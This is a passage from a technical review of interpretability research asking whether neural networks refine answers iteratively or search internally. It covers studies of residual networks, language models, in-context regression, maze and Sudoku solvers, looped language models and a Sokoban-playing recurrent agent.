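Here aₖ is the feature's value after block k, and A is the value it converges to. Greff and colleagues checked this on 5,000 images with a 50-layer residual network. In the first three of its four stages, the average error was close to zero and its spread shrank from block to block. In the fourth stage, the estimates were too low.

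This is a fairly weak test. A block passes the first part if its output averages zero over the dataset, whatever it does to individual images. If the stage's final output is used in place of A, even a random walk would pass the second part, because its distance to the end point tends to shrink as fewer steps remain.

Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, defined refinement by its effect on the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. If a block adds a small output F to the activations h, then:

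```
loss(h + F) ≈ loss(h) + F · (gradient of the loss at h)
```

A block lowers the loss if its output points against the gradient. Jastrzębski and colleagues measured the cosine of the angle between the two, which is −1 for opposite directions and 0 for unrelated ones. It was negative for the blocks of all four architectures they tested, especially the later blocks. But it was only about −0.1 in the last block of a 110-layer network, so most of that block's output was unrelated to the gradient. Any small change that improves the answer has a negative cosine, so the measurement shows that the blocks improve the answer gradually, but not how they do it. The blocks can't compute this gradient because it depends on the correct label, so they can only move in a direction that usually helped in training.

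Early blocks behaved differently. In two of the architectures, the first few blocks changed the activations by up to twice their original size, and removing the first block was catastrophic. The later blocks were similar to one another but not interchangeable. When Jastrzębski and colleagues made most blocks in each stage share weights, the activations exploded. With a fix for this, the 110-layer network with shared weights had a test error of 6.62% on CIFAR-10. The unshared version, which had three times as many weights, had an error of 6.13%, and an ordinary 38-layer network with about as many weights as the shared one had an error of 6.99%.

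### Do language models build on their own results?

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) asked whether the later layers of a language model compute something new from the results of earlier layers. They gave Llama 3.1 70B grade-school maths problems, skipped one layer at a time and measured how much the outputs of later layers changed. Skipping a layer in the first half changed those outputs a lot, but skipping one in the second half changed them little, even though it affected the model's prediction about as much. Skipping a second-half layer only at earlier tokens had almost no effect on how the model processed later tokens. They concluded that the second half mostly adjusts next-token probabilities.

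A model that solves problems step by step should rely more on its later layers when a problem has more steps. Csordás and colleagues found no sign of this on questions that require combining several facts or on competition maths problems of increasing difficulty. They also trained linear maps to predict the activations of a 14-billion-parameter model from those of a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, as if the larger model did the same computation in smaller steps.

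Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, also found that the share of layers used did not vary systematically with model size or task difficulty. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) reports that in protein language models, too, many late layers matter little for later tokens, and that this pattern strengthens with scale.

These measurements may have been too coarse, since they averaged over many tokens and used loose definitions of difficulty. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) used short stories about family relationships that the model had to complete with one word. A story might state that Ann has a son, Ben, and that Ben has a sister, Cleo, and then end with "Therefore, Cleo is Ann's". Each story linked two to ten relationships in a chain. In several of the larger models, the logit lens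 showed the right answer a few layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. Most of the smaller models showed little difference.

The effect was clearer in GPT-2 and Pythia models after training on the stories. When Curth and colleagues adjusted all the weights, the answers to longer chains appeared later in the network, but the models did worse on chains longer than those in training. When they adjusted only the attention layers, the models handled longer chains, but the timing of the answers differed little. Curth and colleagues suggest that a model that uses all its layers for ten relationships may not have enough for fifteen, as one would expect if it works step by step. Csordás and colleagues also found that small models trained from scratch on maths used more layers for later steps, so the transformer design alone doesn't explain why pretrained models don't do this more.

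Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, directly measured how much layers depend on one another. For two layers, they took the difference between what the second adds after the first has run and what it would add if the first were missing. For larger groups, they subtracted everything that smaller groups could explain. They divided the remainder, the joint component, by the size of the last layer's actual output.

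In Pythia-6.9B, this ratio rose over training from 0.30 to 0.54 for pairs of neighbouring layers and from 0.02 to 1.40 for groups of six. Deleting the joint component of three layers multiplied the model's perplexity by 809, while a random change of the same size doubled it. In Amber-7B, the factors were only 1.8 and 1.05, but deleting the joint component had the larger effect in all 35 comparisons.

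Each step of an iterative procedure depends on the steps before it, although Kim and Lim contrast joint computation with "nearly independent refinements". In the Gaussian network with a correct mean of 1, a single layer moves the estimate from 0 to 0.5. A second layer then adds 0.25, but it would have added 0.5 without the first. The joint component is the difference, −0.25. It is as large as the second layer's actual output, so the ratio of their sizes is 1. The ratio therefore can't distinguish a network that repeatedly refines one estimate from a network that computes new results from old ones.

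These results are also consistent with those of Csordás and colleagues, who found that layers in the first half of the network build on one another. Kim and Lim mapped the joint computation in only one model, where it was concentrated fairly early in the network.

### Gradient descent in a single forward pass

Researchers can identify a network's procedure more precisely if they train it on a single mathematical task, such as in-context linear regression. Each input lists pairs of x and y that follow a rule y = w · x, then gives a new x, and the network has to output the matching y. The hidden w is different for every input, so the network can't have stored it during training.

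A transformer uses attention to combine information from different tokens. It computes a query, a key and a value for each token as linear functions of that token's activations. Each token receives a sum of the other tokens' values, weighted by how well their keys match its query. In linear attention, the weight is the dot product of key and query. Standard transformers also pass these products through a softmax, which policy networks also use to turn scores into probabilities.

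von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed that one layer of linear attention can carry out one step of gradient descent. With N examples, a step size η and a starting point of w = 0, the algebra is:

```
loss:              L(w) = 1/(2N) × Σ (w · xᵢ − yᵢ)²
after one step:    w = (η/N) × Σ yᵢ xᵢ
prediction for x:  w · x = (η/N) × Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · x)
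```

The last line is also the formula for linear attention, with x as the query, each xᵢ as a key, each yᵢ as a value and η/N as a fixed weight. The layer therefore computes the prediction that one step of gradient descent would give, without explicitly representing w.

The layer also replaces each yᵢ with the remaining error, yᵢ − w · xᵢ. It can compute this with the same attention operation, using each example token's own xᵢ as the query. The next layer applies the same formula to these errors and adds the result to the prediction.

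Suppose there are two examples, (x = 1, y = 2) and (x = 2, y = 4), the new x is 3, and η/N is 0.1. The hidden w is 2, so the right answer is 6.

1. The first layer computes 0.1 × (2 × 1 × 3 + 4 × 2 × 3) = 3, the prediction for w = 1. The remainders are 2 − 1 = 1 and 4 − 2 = 2.
2. The second layer adds 0.1 × (1 × 1 × 3 + 2 × 2 × 3) = 1.5, which makes 4.5. The remainders are now 0.5 and 1.
3. The third layer adds 0.75, which makes 5.25.

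The error halves at every layer, as it did in the Gaussian network. Unlike in that network, the layers here compute the true gradient, because the examples in the input determine it.

A layer that can do this may not learn to do it in training. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer of linear attention on random problems with ten examples and ten input dimensions. Its error matched that of one gradient step with the best step size, even for ranges of x not seen in training. Its weights matched the construction up to a scaling factor, and averaging the trained and constructed weights gave a layer that worked just as well. The match in weights is stronger evidence than the match in error that the layer learned this construction.

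Deeper networks did better than gradient descent with one ordinary step per layer. Gradient descent is slow when the inputs vary much more in some directions than in others, because a step size that suits the high-variance directions is too small for the rest. Von Oswald and colleagues reproduced the deeper networks' results with a variant of gradient descent that also shrinks the inputs at each step, mostly in the directions where they vary most.

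The match was worse for designs closer to a standard transformer. A single softmax layer could not equal one gradient step. When x and y arrived as separate tokens, a two-layer network performed only as well as one gradient step, apparently because it used its first layer to join each x to its y.

### A faster rival

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, argued that transformers learn something closer to Newton's method. The exact solution in the example above is the sum of the products xᵢyᵢ, which is 10, divided by the sum of the squares xᵢ², which is 5. With more dimensions, the second sum becomes a matrix S, and dividing by it means finding its inverse. The iterative form of Newton's method keeps an estimate M of the inverse and improves it with this rule:

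```
new M = 2M − M S M
```

With S = 5 and a first estimate of 0.1, M goes from 0.1 to 0.15, 0.1875 and 0.1992, towards the exact value of 0.2. Multiplying by 10 gives w, and multiplying by 3 gives the prediction:

| Step | Gradient descent | Newton's method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 5.25 | 5.625 |
| 4 | 5.625 | 5.977 |

Gradient descent halves the remaining error at each step. Newton's method squares the fraction of the error that remains, so that fraction goes from 1/2 to 1/4, 1/16 and 1/256.

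Fu and colleagues trained a standard transformer with softmax attention and fitted a separate output layer at each depth to read its prediction. Each of the middle layers made about as much progress as three Newton iterations, and some made as much progress as hundreds of gradient descent steps. Like Newton's method, the transformer also performed well on inputs that varied much more in some directions than in others.

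These results count strongly against plain gradient descent in such networks, but they are based on predictions and not on weights. Fu and colleagues proved that a transformer can carry out one Newton iteration per layer, plus a few layers for preparation. Their trained network progressed three times as fast, so it evidently did not use that construction. They also note that others have since found a variant of gradient descent that converges as fast as Newton's method. (Transformers can implement such methods for other problems as well. Giannou, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?*, proved that they can approximate a second-order method for logistic regression, which predicts one of two classes.)

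Whichever algorithm the network uses, it holds one prediction and revises it. It never sets two values of w side by side and keeps the one with the lower loss. In-context regression is therefore good evidence of iterative inference but no evidence of search. (Von Oswald and colleagues call their networks mesa-optimizers, which is a further claim.)

### Do ordinary language models do this?

The regression networks were trained only on regression problems, whereas language models are trained to predict text. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) argues that one can't infer what language models do from what the regression networks do. In a model the size of LLaMA-7B, the construction by von Oswald and colleagues would require key and query matrices with more than 99.99% of their entries equal to zero. The real matrices are much less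 sparse.

Shen and colleagues also point out that gradient descent on a batch of examples gives the same result whatever order the examples are in, because it sums over them. But LLaMA-7B's answers changed when the researchers reordered eight examples in its input. The same argument applies to Newton's method, which also sums over the examples.

This rules out exact equivalence, but a model could still run an approximate version of either algorithm in which an example's position has some influence. Shen and colleagues compared in-context learning with fine-tuning, in which gradient descent changes the language model's own weights. Von Oswald and colleagues make the narrower proposal that the forward pass optimizes a small model implicit in the activations. The differences that Shen and colleagues found are therefore evidence against a general equivalence with fine-tuning, but they don't settle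 whether language models optimize an implicit model in this way on particular tasks.

### Climbing a tree from the goal

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, studied a task that looks more like search. The network receives the edges of a tree in which each node has at most two children, together with the root and a goal, and has to output the path from one to the other. The goal is always a leaf, a node without children. In this small example, the root is 1 and the goal is 7:

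```
      1
     / \
    2   3
   / \   \
  4   5   6
           \
            7
```

Starting from the root, one would have to choose between 2 and 3 without knowing which leads to 7. Starting from the goal, there is nothing to choose, because every node has only one parent. The network uses this fact:

1. The first layer attaches to each child the name of its parent, and copies the goal, 7, to the last position in the input.
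2. The second layer finds the edge that ends in 7 and copies its parent, 6, to the last position.
3. The third layer does the same for 6 and copies 3.
4. The fourth layer copies 1, which is the current position. The next node on the path is therefore 3.

This is called backward chaining. The transformer had six layers and 1.2 million parameters, and was trained on 150,000 trees with 16 nodes each. It output the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees. It had to determine each node in a single forward pass because it could not write out intermediate steps.

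Brinkmann and colleagues tested their account with causal scrubbing, a stricter form of activation patching. If the third layer contributes only the node two edges above the goal, its attention output should be interchangeable between any two trees that have the same node there. They swapped each layer's outputs between trees that matched at the relevant node, and the network kept nearly all its performance for paths of up to five edges. Five edges is the limit for a six-layer network because the first layer only prepares the edges.

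For longer paths, the network also climbs from other nodes at the same time. It stores these pieces of path at positions whose content it no longer needs, such as commas, and later joins them to the piece that ends at the goal. If one position holds B → C → goal and another holds A → E → B, the network can move from B to A in one step. Replacing the activations at these storage positions with those from another tree had no effect on paths of up to four edges and almost none on paths of five, but considerably impaired performance on longer ones.

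The last two layers add a heuristic that raises the scores of the current node's non-leaf children, since a leaf that isn't the goal is a dead end. This would not help at node 1 in the tree above, because nodes 2 and 3 both have children.

Backward chaining is iterative, and the causal tests show that the network relies on it. But it isn't search, because the network never compares one path with another. The stored pieces are parts of the tree, not competing answers. Only the heuristic compares alternatives, and it looks just one step ahead.

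The detailed analysis covered only inputs that list the edges from the leaves upwards, although the network was trained on shuffled lists. Brinkmann and colleagues also caution that language models may solve such problems differently. For example, a model that can write out its steps needs much less depth. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) proves that a one-layer transformer can learn to solve the tree task by writing the path from the goal to the root and then reversing it.

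### Searching a graph

In a general graph, several edges can lead into the same node, so a search that starts from the goal still has to choose which edge to follow. Saparov and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on such graphs in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* and found that the models can learn to search if the training examples are suitable.

The trained network stores at each node the set of nodes reachable from it, and each layer extends these sets by merging them. Suppose A leads to B, B to C, C to D and D to E. At first, A's set contains only B. Merging it with B's set adds C. C's set by then includes D and E, so the next merge adds both. The range can double with every layer, as in the halfway-point rule for mazes, whereas the tree network's chain grows by only one edge per layer. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) cites a theoretical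 result consistent with this, that the number of layers needed to determine whether two nodes are connected grows with the logarithm of the graph's size.

With these sets, a network at a fork only has to check which neighbour can reach the goal. This meets a modest definition of search, because the neighbours are candidates and the network applies the same test to each. It works on all the routes in parallel instead of following one and backtracking if it fails.

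Path merging explained almost all the examples that Saparov and colleagues analysed, although the network may also have used heuristics on some of them. But the task became harder for transformers to learn as the graphs grew, and adding parameters did not solve the problem. Models of all sizes still struggled with larger graphs when they could write out intermediate steps. So training may fail to find a search algorithm even when the network has enough layers to represent it. The researchers did not rule out that much larger models would succeed. They also suggested training on easier graphs first, or using looped transformers, which apply the same layers repeatedly.

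## Whether extra running time improves the answer

Because a recurrent network reuses its weights, researchers can train it with 20 repetitions and then run it with 2,000. If the extra repetitions let it solve harder problems than those in its training data, it must be doing useful computation at run time.

Such a network keeps a state z, a set of activations that it updates at every step. For an input x, the rule is:

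```
next z = f(x, z)
answer = h(z)
```

Here f is the repeated part of the network, and h turns the state into an answer. The state converges if it approaches a fixed point, which is a state that f leaves unchanged. *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation* (Anil, Pokle and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a state z that is a single number. Under the rule (z + 1)/2, the state approaches 1 from any starting value. For example, 9 becomes 5, then 3, 2 and 1.5. Under the rule z + 1, the state keeps growing and never converges.

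Deep thinking networks run f for a chosen number of steps, usually on puzzles. Equilibrium models solve for the fixed point of f, either by applying f repeatedly or by using a numerical equation solver. In looped transformers, f is a stack of transformer layers.

### From small mazes to larger ones

Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021), in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, trained deep thinking networks on easy problems, then tested them on harder ones and let them run for extra steps. For mazes, they trained on 9 by 9 grids and tested on 13 by 13 grids. Networks trained with 20 steps solved about half of the larger mazes in 20 steps and more than 70% in 25.

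Some of this gain could come simply from information travelling further across the image. The networks were convolutional, so each layer updates a point using only its immediate neighbours, and information needs many layers to cross a large maze. Schwarzschild and colleagues checked this on another task, in which the network reads a string of bits and outputs, at each position, whether the number of ones so far is odd. After training on 32-bit strings, the recurrent networks solved more than 90% of longer strings when given extra steps. Ordinary networks, with separate weights in every layer, did far worse even when information could travel just as far. Making them deeper, up to 528 layers, raised their best score on 40-bit strings to only 53%.

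The networks also solved more chess puzzles with extra steps, but the gains were modest. On mazes and bit strings of the training size, extra steps slightly lowered accuracy. Schwarzschild and colleagues took each answer from the step at which the network was most confident, which hid some later errors. In one example, the network had the right path through a maze at steps 7 and 8 but got a few squares wrong at step 9.

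### Overthinking and its remedy

Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, call this loss of accuracy overthinking. The 2021 networks received the maze only at the start, so if the state became distorted over many steps, nothing could restore the missing information. Bansal and colleagues made two changes:

- **Recall:** the network receives the original input again at every step, as in the rule above.
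- **Progressive training:** the network runs for a random number of steps, and training then rewards it for reaching the solution from there in a further random number of steps. This discourages behaviour that works only at a particular step, such as the fifth.

They trained on 9 by 9 mazes with at most 30 steps. The best average accuracies on larger mazes were:

| Network | 13 by 13 | 59 by 59 |
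|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, separate weights | 38.2% | 0% |
| Recurrent | 85.6% | 0% |
| Recurrent, progressive training | 86.1% | 0% |
| Recurrent, recall | 99.9% | 82.7% |
| Recurrent, recall and progressive training | 99.9% | 97.3% |

The 97.3% result took about 984 steps, more than 30 times the maximum used in training. The same design solved 74 of 100 mazes of 201 by 201 squares and got at most seven pixels wrong in each of the others.

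Bansal and colleagues also ran a network on one maze for 50 steps, then switched to a different maze without resetting the network's state. With recall and progressive training, the network solved the new maze essentially every time, but without recall it never did. When they moved the goal two squares during a run, the networks with recall found the new path within a few steps. A stored answer would not adjust like this, but any method that keeps checking its state against the input could, even one that doesn't compare routes.

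In chess, the two changes raised accuracy from 78.8% to 82.7% on puzzles just above the training difficulty and kept it from declining after about 70 steps, as it otherwise did. On much harder puzzles, accuracy seemed to reach a limit, so what makes a chess puzzle hard may not mainly be the number of steps it needs. *DART* (2026) keeps the recurrent design and changes only the training, on the grounds that these problems have far more invalid solutions than valid ones.

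### Whether the starting point matters

Anil and colleagues call a network path independent if it reaches the same outcome from any starting state. They expected such networks to benefit more from extra steps. For example, gradient descent in a bowl-shaped valley reaches the bottom from any starting point, so more steps bring it closer. A weather simulation, by contrast, depends on its starting conditions, and running it for longer does not improve the forecast for a given day.

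The researchers measured path independence by running a network on an input, running it again on the same input from the final state it had reached on a different one, and comparing the two final states. A score of 1 means the final states point in the same direction. On 13 by 13 mazes, a network with a score of 1.00 was 100% accurate, and one with a score of 0.32 was 87% accurate. The researchers then searched for starting states that would mislead the networks. The network with the score of 1.00 still solved every maze, while the other solved none.

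Path independence could correlate with accuracy without causing it, so Anil and colleagues also changed how they trained networks on the bit-string task. Starting half the examples from random states, or varying the number of steps, increased both path independence and accuracy on harder strings. Penalizing path independence reduced both. This is good evidence that path independence helps accuracy, at least on that task.

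A network can be path independent without reaching a fixed point. It can end up repeating a cycle of states and still give the right answer, as long as it enters the same cycle from every starting state.

### Mazes that differ in more than size

In *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, Brandon Knutson and colleagues tested DT-Net, a network from Bansal and colleagues, and PI-Net, an equilibrium model from Anil and colleagues. With 3,000 steps, DT-Net solved every test maze up to 99 by 99 squares. Like the training mazes, these all had a single route and started in a dead end.

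DT-Net's close agreement with dead-end filling explains how it could handle such large mazes. The 5 by 5 maze from earlier, with the extra wall, has no loops. The numbers below show the round in which dead-end filling removes each cell:

```
S . . . .
4 # # # .
3 # 1 # .
2 # 2 # .
1 # G . .
```

After four rounds, only the route remains. *The Confidence Shortcut* (2026) explains that the rule always ends this way in a maze without loops, because every cell off the route eventually becomes a dead end. After two rounds, two paths still leave S. Dead-end filling never compares these paths, but a picture of the network's output at that stage would still seem to show it comparing them. Schwarzschild and colleagues published a picture like this, with two routes leaving one end of a maze at step 4 and one at step 7.

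An Alignment Forum post, *a recurrent cnn finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, describes the same process in a network with DT-Net's design. The network's output marked the dead ends first, and the marks then spread back along the corridors. At a junction, the marks stopped until only one branch remained open. The post relies on pictures of a single maze, so Knutson and colleagues' much larger comparison is stronger evidence.

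DT-Net no longer matches dead-end filling when the start can be anywhere in the maze. Its accuracy on 9 by 9 mazes fell from 100% to 72%, and PI-Net's fell to 94%. Extra steps did not help. Dead-end filling still solves these mazes, including the one above, where two paths leave the start. DT-Net therefore learned a narrower procedure that matches dead-end filling on mazes like those in training.

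Both networks also failed on mazes with loops. DT-Net left the loops in its answer, as dead-end filling does, and its output did not change after 30 steps. If it had been tested only on larger mazes, its success would have suggested that it had a general method for solving mazes. Knutson and colleagues then trained new networks on mazes in which each wall had a small chance of being removed, which creates loops. A 1% chance greatly improved overall accuracy, but the networks became worse at larger mazes, and the researchers could not identify the networks' algorithm.

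Knutson and colleagues also found that convergence does not reliably indicate correctness. They analysed DT-Net's states on 100 mazes of size 59 by 59. It ended in a cycle on all of them, usually between two states, though it still gives correct answers on mazes of this size. PI-Net always reached a fixed point but made some errors on the larger mazes.

### Looped language models

*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to Huginn, a language model with 3.5 billion parameters. Two layers process the input, a block of four layers runs repeatedly, and two more layers produce the next token. With 32 loops, each token passes through 132 layers. The number of loops varied randomly during training, averaging about 32. As with recall, the repeated block received the processed input on every loop.

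On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, accuracy rose from 57.2% with 4 loops to 66.1% with 8, 68.4% with 16 and 69.9% with 32. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems for which the model also wrote out its working, accuracy rose from zero with one loop to 42% with 32. This comparison exaggerates the benefit of looping, because the model almost never ran with a single loop in training. A separate model with no loops provides a more informative comparison. After training on the same amount of text, it scored 2.2% on GSM8K and the looped model scored 10.2%, although the looped model used much more computation per token.

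The number of useful loops depended on the input. On ARC-Challenge, a harder set of science questions, accuracy levelled off after 8 to 12 loops when the input contained only the question, after about 20 with one worked example, and after about 32 with 25 to 50 examples. This suggests the model used the loops to process information in its input.

Geiping and colleagues hope that looping will let a model explore several directions at once, but their experiments do not test this. They tracked the model's state over many loops and found that it usually settled, sometimes moved in an orbit and occasionally drifted in one direction. None of these patterns shows whether the state contains competing answers.

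Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, examined what the loops compute in Huginn and three other models. In three of the four, including Huginn, each layer's output settled to its own fixed value, so the state followed the same path through the block on every loop. In most of the models, each loop also resembled a full pass through an ordinary transformer, because the spread of attention over the tokens changed in a similar way from layer to layer. Huginn was an exception, but its internal representations became more useful for answering questions over about the first ten loops. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) uses the logit lens to look for hidden reasoning steps in Huginn. Blayney and colleagues report that the predictions it decodes also follow a cycle.

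The fourth model, Ouro, does not receive its input again on each loop. When it ran for more loops than in training, its state kept drifting and its performance fell, whereas Huginn's performance stayed the same or improved. To test whether stability was responsible, Blayney and colleagues trained small models that differed in how much of the old state they carried into the next loop. If a model keeps a quarter of the state each time, an early state's direct contribution shrinks to about a thousandth of its original size after five loops. This model remained stable beyond its training limit of 16 loops, while a model that kept the whole state got worse.

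Stability prevents overthinking, but it doesn't make extra loops useful. Most of the reported gains in language models occur within the range of loops used in training, whereas the maze networks went from 30 steps in training to nearly 1,000 in testing. If the state will settle anyway, a model can solve for the fixed point directly, as *Solve the Loop* (2026) proposes. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) notes that each loop also adds another pass through the block and, in standard implementations, more stored data for every token.

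### Which part of a puzzle solver matters

Rodrigues and Kang tested whether the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) benefits from having both a high-level and a low-level state by comparing it with other networks of similar size on very hard Sudokus. HRM and two recurrent transformers with only one state improved over 16 steps. Two networks that did not repeatedly refine an answer continued to get more than 30 of the 81 cells wrong. One of the single-state transformers solved slightly more puzzles than HRM, so repetition appears to matter much more than having two levels.

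Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, simplified the design further. The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) uses a single network of two layers to update both a working state z and an answer y:

```
repeat several times:  z = f(z, y + x)
then:                  y = f(y, z)
```

TRM, with 7 million parameters, solved about 45% of ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples, while HRM, with 27 million, solved 40.3%, according to *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026). *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) reports a separate test in which adding more working states to TRM lowered its score from 87.4% to 77.6%. TRM's training also differs from HRM's. According to *Dynamical Systems Theory Behind a Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2026), TRM's training calculates gradients through more of the updates and averages the weights over time.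 TRM's advantage over HRM therefore can't be credited to its simpler structure alone.

Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, found that HRM's error on Sudoku falls smoothly with each step when averaged over many puzzles. On a single puzzle, however, the error often stays almost level for many steps and then drops to zero at once. Sudden drops at different steps on different puzzles can produce a smooth average, so an average curve is weak evidence that a network gradually refines its answers.

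HRM sometimes reached a wrong answer and stayed there. It could also fail on a Sudoku with one empty cell, or solve an easy puzzle and then spoil the solution. Ren and Liu attribute these failures on easy puzzles to training only on very hard ones, which gave the network little training in keeping a finished solution unchanged. Adding partly solved puzzles to the training set fixed them and raised accuracy on hard puzzles from 55.0% to 59.9%.

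Ren and Liu describe HRM as guessing. A series of guesses would be a search if the network evaluated each one and moved on because it had failed, but they did not show that it does this. Rodrigues and Kang used probes to read rule violations from HRM's states but, as with mazes, found no sign that the network relied on the directions the probes used. Ren and Liu increased accuracy to 96.9% by also combining answers from altered versions of each puzzle and from several trained versions of the network. This method uses several candidates but chooses between them outside the network.

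### What the number of steps reveals

Extra steps can help even when no alternatives are compared, so measuring what makes the required number of steps grow is more informative. In the maze above, dead-end filling needs four rounds because the longest side branch has four cells. The wavefront needs ten because the goal is ten moves away. A search that tries one route at a time and happens to go down first needs 18 moves because it goes four down, four back and ten to the goal.

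If the branch on the left is made five cells longer, dead-end filling takes nine rounds and the one-route search takes 28 moves, but the wavefront still takes ten rounds. Adding another side branch no longer than the longest one would slow the one-route search if it entered that branch, but would not slow dead-end filling. A network may complete several rounds in one step, so experimenters should compare how the counts grow rather than the counts themselves.

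A network may still search even if extra steps don't improve its answer. The seven-layer tree search described earlier finishes in one pass, and repeating it would not search any deeper. HRM's maze answers largely settle after the first high-level update, but several low-level updates come before it, and these could carry out a short search. A network that searches can also fail on unfamiliar problems. *When Intermediate Supervision Doesn't Help* describes recurrent networks that learned systematic search strategies for mazes and reproduced them at test time. These networks generalized worse than networks trained only on the answers, and they failed on mazes with a different structure.

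## Plans inside a recurrent network that plays Sokoban

Researchers have to examine a recurrent network's activations and weights to learn what it does with its steps, because the number of steps doesn't show this. They have done this in unusual detail for a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets.

### Why a wrong push can lose the game

The player moves one square up, down, left or right on a walled grid. Moving into a box pushes it one square in the same direction, unless a wall or another box is in the way. The player can't pull boxes, so some pushes are impossible to undo. In this small level, @ is the player, B is a box and T is its target:

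```
# # # # #
# . . . #
# . B . #
# . @ T #
# # # # #
```

Moving up pushes the box against the top wall. The player can then never get above the box to push it down to the target in the bottom row, so this one move makes the level unsolvable. The solution takes six moves: left, up, right (pushing the box right), up, right and down (pushing it onto the target).

The levels in the experiments usually have four boxes and four targets in an area of 8 by 8 squares. Pushing one box onto the nearest target can block the way to another, so the obvious next push is often a mistake.

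### An agent trained without a model of the game

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC) agent. Each of its three layers has a grid of activations that matches the board, with 32 numbers per square. A layer updates every square using the same weights, based mainly on that square and its neighbours. The three layers run three times per move, and each run is called a tick. The activations carry over to the next move, so a plan can develop over several moves.

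The training was model-free, meaning that nobody programmed the rules into the agent or trained a part of it to predict the next board. The agent gained reward for putting boxes on targets and for finishing a level, and lost a little for every move. After a billion moves, it solved 99% of new levels from the easiest set. A residual network without recurrence solved 96%, and I2A, an agent with built-in machinery for simulating future moves, solved 84%. A recurrent network whose activations did not form a grid solved 74%.

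Guez and colleagues judged whether an agent plans by how well it copes with new situations, learns from few examples and uses extra time. They were reluctant to deny that a network plans if it imitates a planner almost perfectly, whatever happens inside it. Their results therefore leave open whether the DRC agent forms plans or relies on very good heuristics.

An explicit tree search guided by a small DRC network still solved more of the hardest levels than a nine-layer version of the agent did (94% versus 80%), but it took 10 hours, while the agent took less than 48 minutes.

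### Extra time and pacing

Guez and colleagues tested whether extra time helps the agent by holding the player still for up to ten steps at the start of a level while the network kept running. The agent then solved about 5% more medium-difficulty levels. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports a gain of 4.7% from six such thinking steps. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports the same gain from showing the network the first observation ten times.

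Much of the gain seems to come from avoiding early mistakes. In levels that the agent solved with six thinking steps but failed without them, it put the first box on a target about four moves too early when it failed.

The agent also delays when no one intervenes, sometimes walking in a circle back to the same square without touching a box, although every move reduces its reward. The 2024 study counted 13,702 of these cycles in medium-difficulty levels, and most began within the first five moves. Taufeeque and colleagues call this behavior "pacing" and argue that it gives the network time to compute.

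Most of the cycles appear to give the agent more time to compute, though some may be accidental. Forcing the agent to take six thinking steps removed about 75% of the early cycles. When the researchers replaced a cycle with the same number of thinking steps, the agent followed its original path for at least 30 moves in at least 60% of levels. They also trained new agents that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving. The smaller the penalty, the more often the agents stood still, but the total time they spent in cycles stayed roughly constant.

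### Reading a plan from the activations

Bush and colleagues looked for plans inside a DRC agent that they had trained themselves. They guessed that the agent would store a plan as a map of the board, and tested for two concepts that apply to each square:

- **Agent approach direction:** the direction in which the player will move the next time it steps onto the square, or "never".
- **Box push direction:** the direction in which the player will next push a box off the square, or "never".

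The correct labels depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers let it finish each level and then labelled the earlier positions. They trained linear probes on 3,000 levels and tested them on 1,000 others. The smallest probes read only the 32 activations at one square of one layer. For comparison, the researchers trained the same kind of probe on the raw board.

Most squares have the label "never", so a probe could be right most of the time without detecting any plan. Bush and colleagues therefore used the F1 score, which is high only if a probe finds most of the squares with a given label and rarely applies that label wrongly. Averaging over the five labels gives these scores for the second layer, where 1 is perfect:

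| Concept | Squares the probe reads | Agent's activations | Raw board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box push direction | 1 | 0.93 | 0.25 |
| Box push direction | 3 by 3 | 0.95 | 0.52 |
| Agent approach direction | 1 | 0.86 | 0.23 |
| Agent approach direction | 3 by 3 | 0.89 | 0.46 |

Probes on the raw board improved a lot when they could also read the neighbouring squares, but probes on the activations hardly improved. The network therefore seems to use each square's activations to store what will happen at that square.

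When the researchers drew the probes' predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Over the first few moves, routes grew forward from boxes and backward from targets, often several at once. Some routes later disappeared. In one level, the arrows first led a box through a corridor where the player could not get behind it to push, then changed to a longer route. In other levels, two boxes initially had routes to the same target, and one route then changed to lead to a different target.

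The plans also responded to changes that never occur in the game. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route, the arrows moved to another route. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the arrows switched to it only in some levels. Routes also appeared on boards without a player, although in some of those levels they later vanished.

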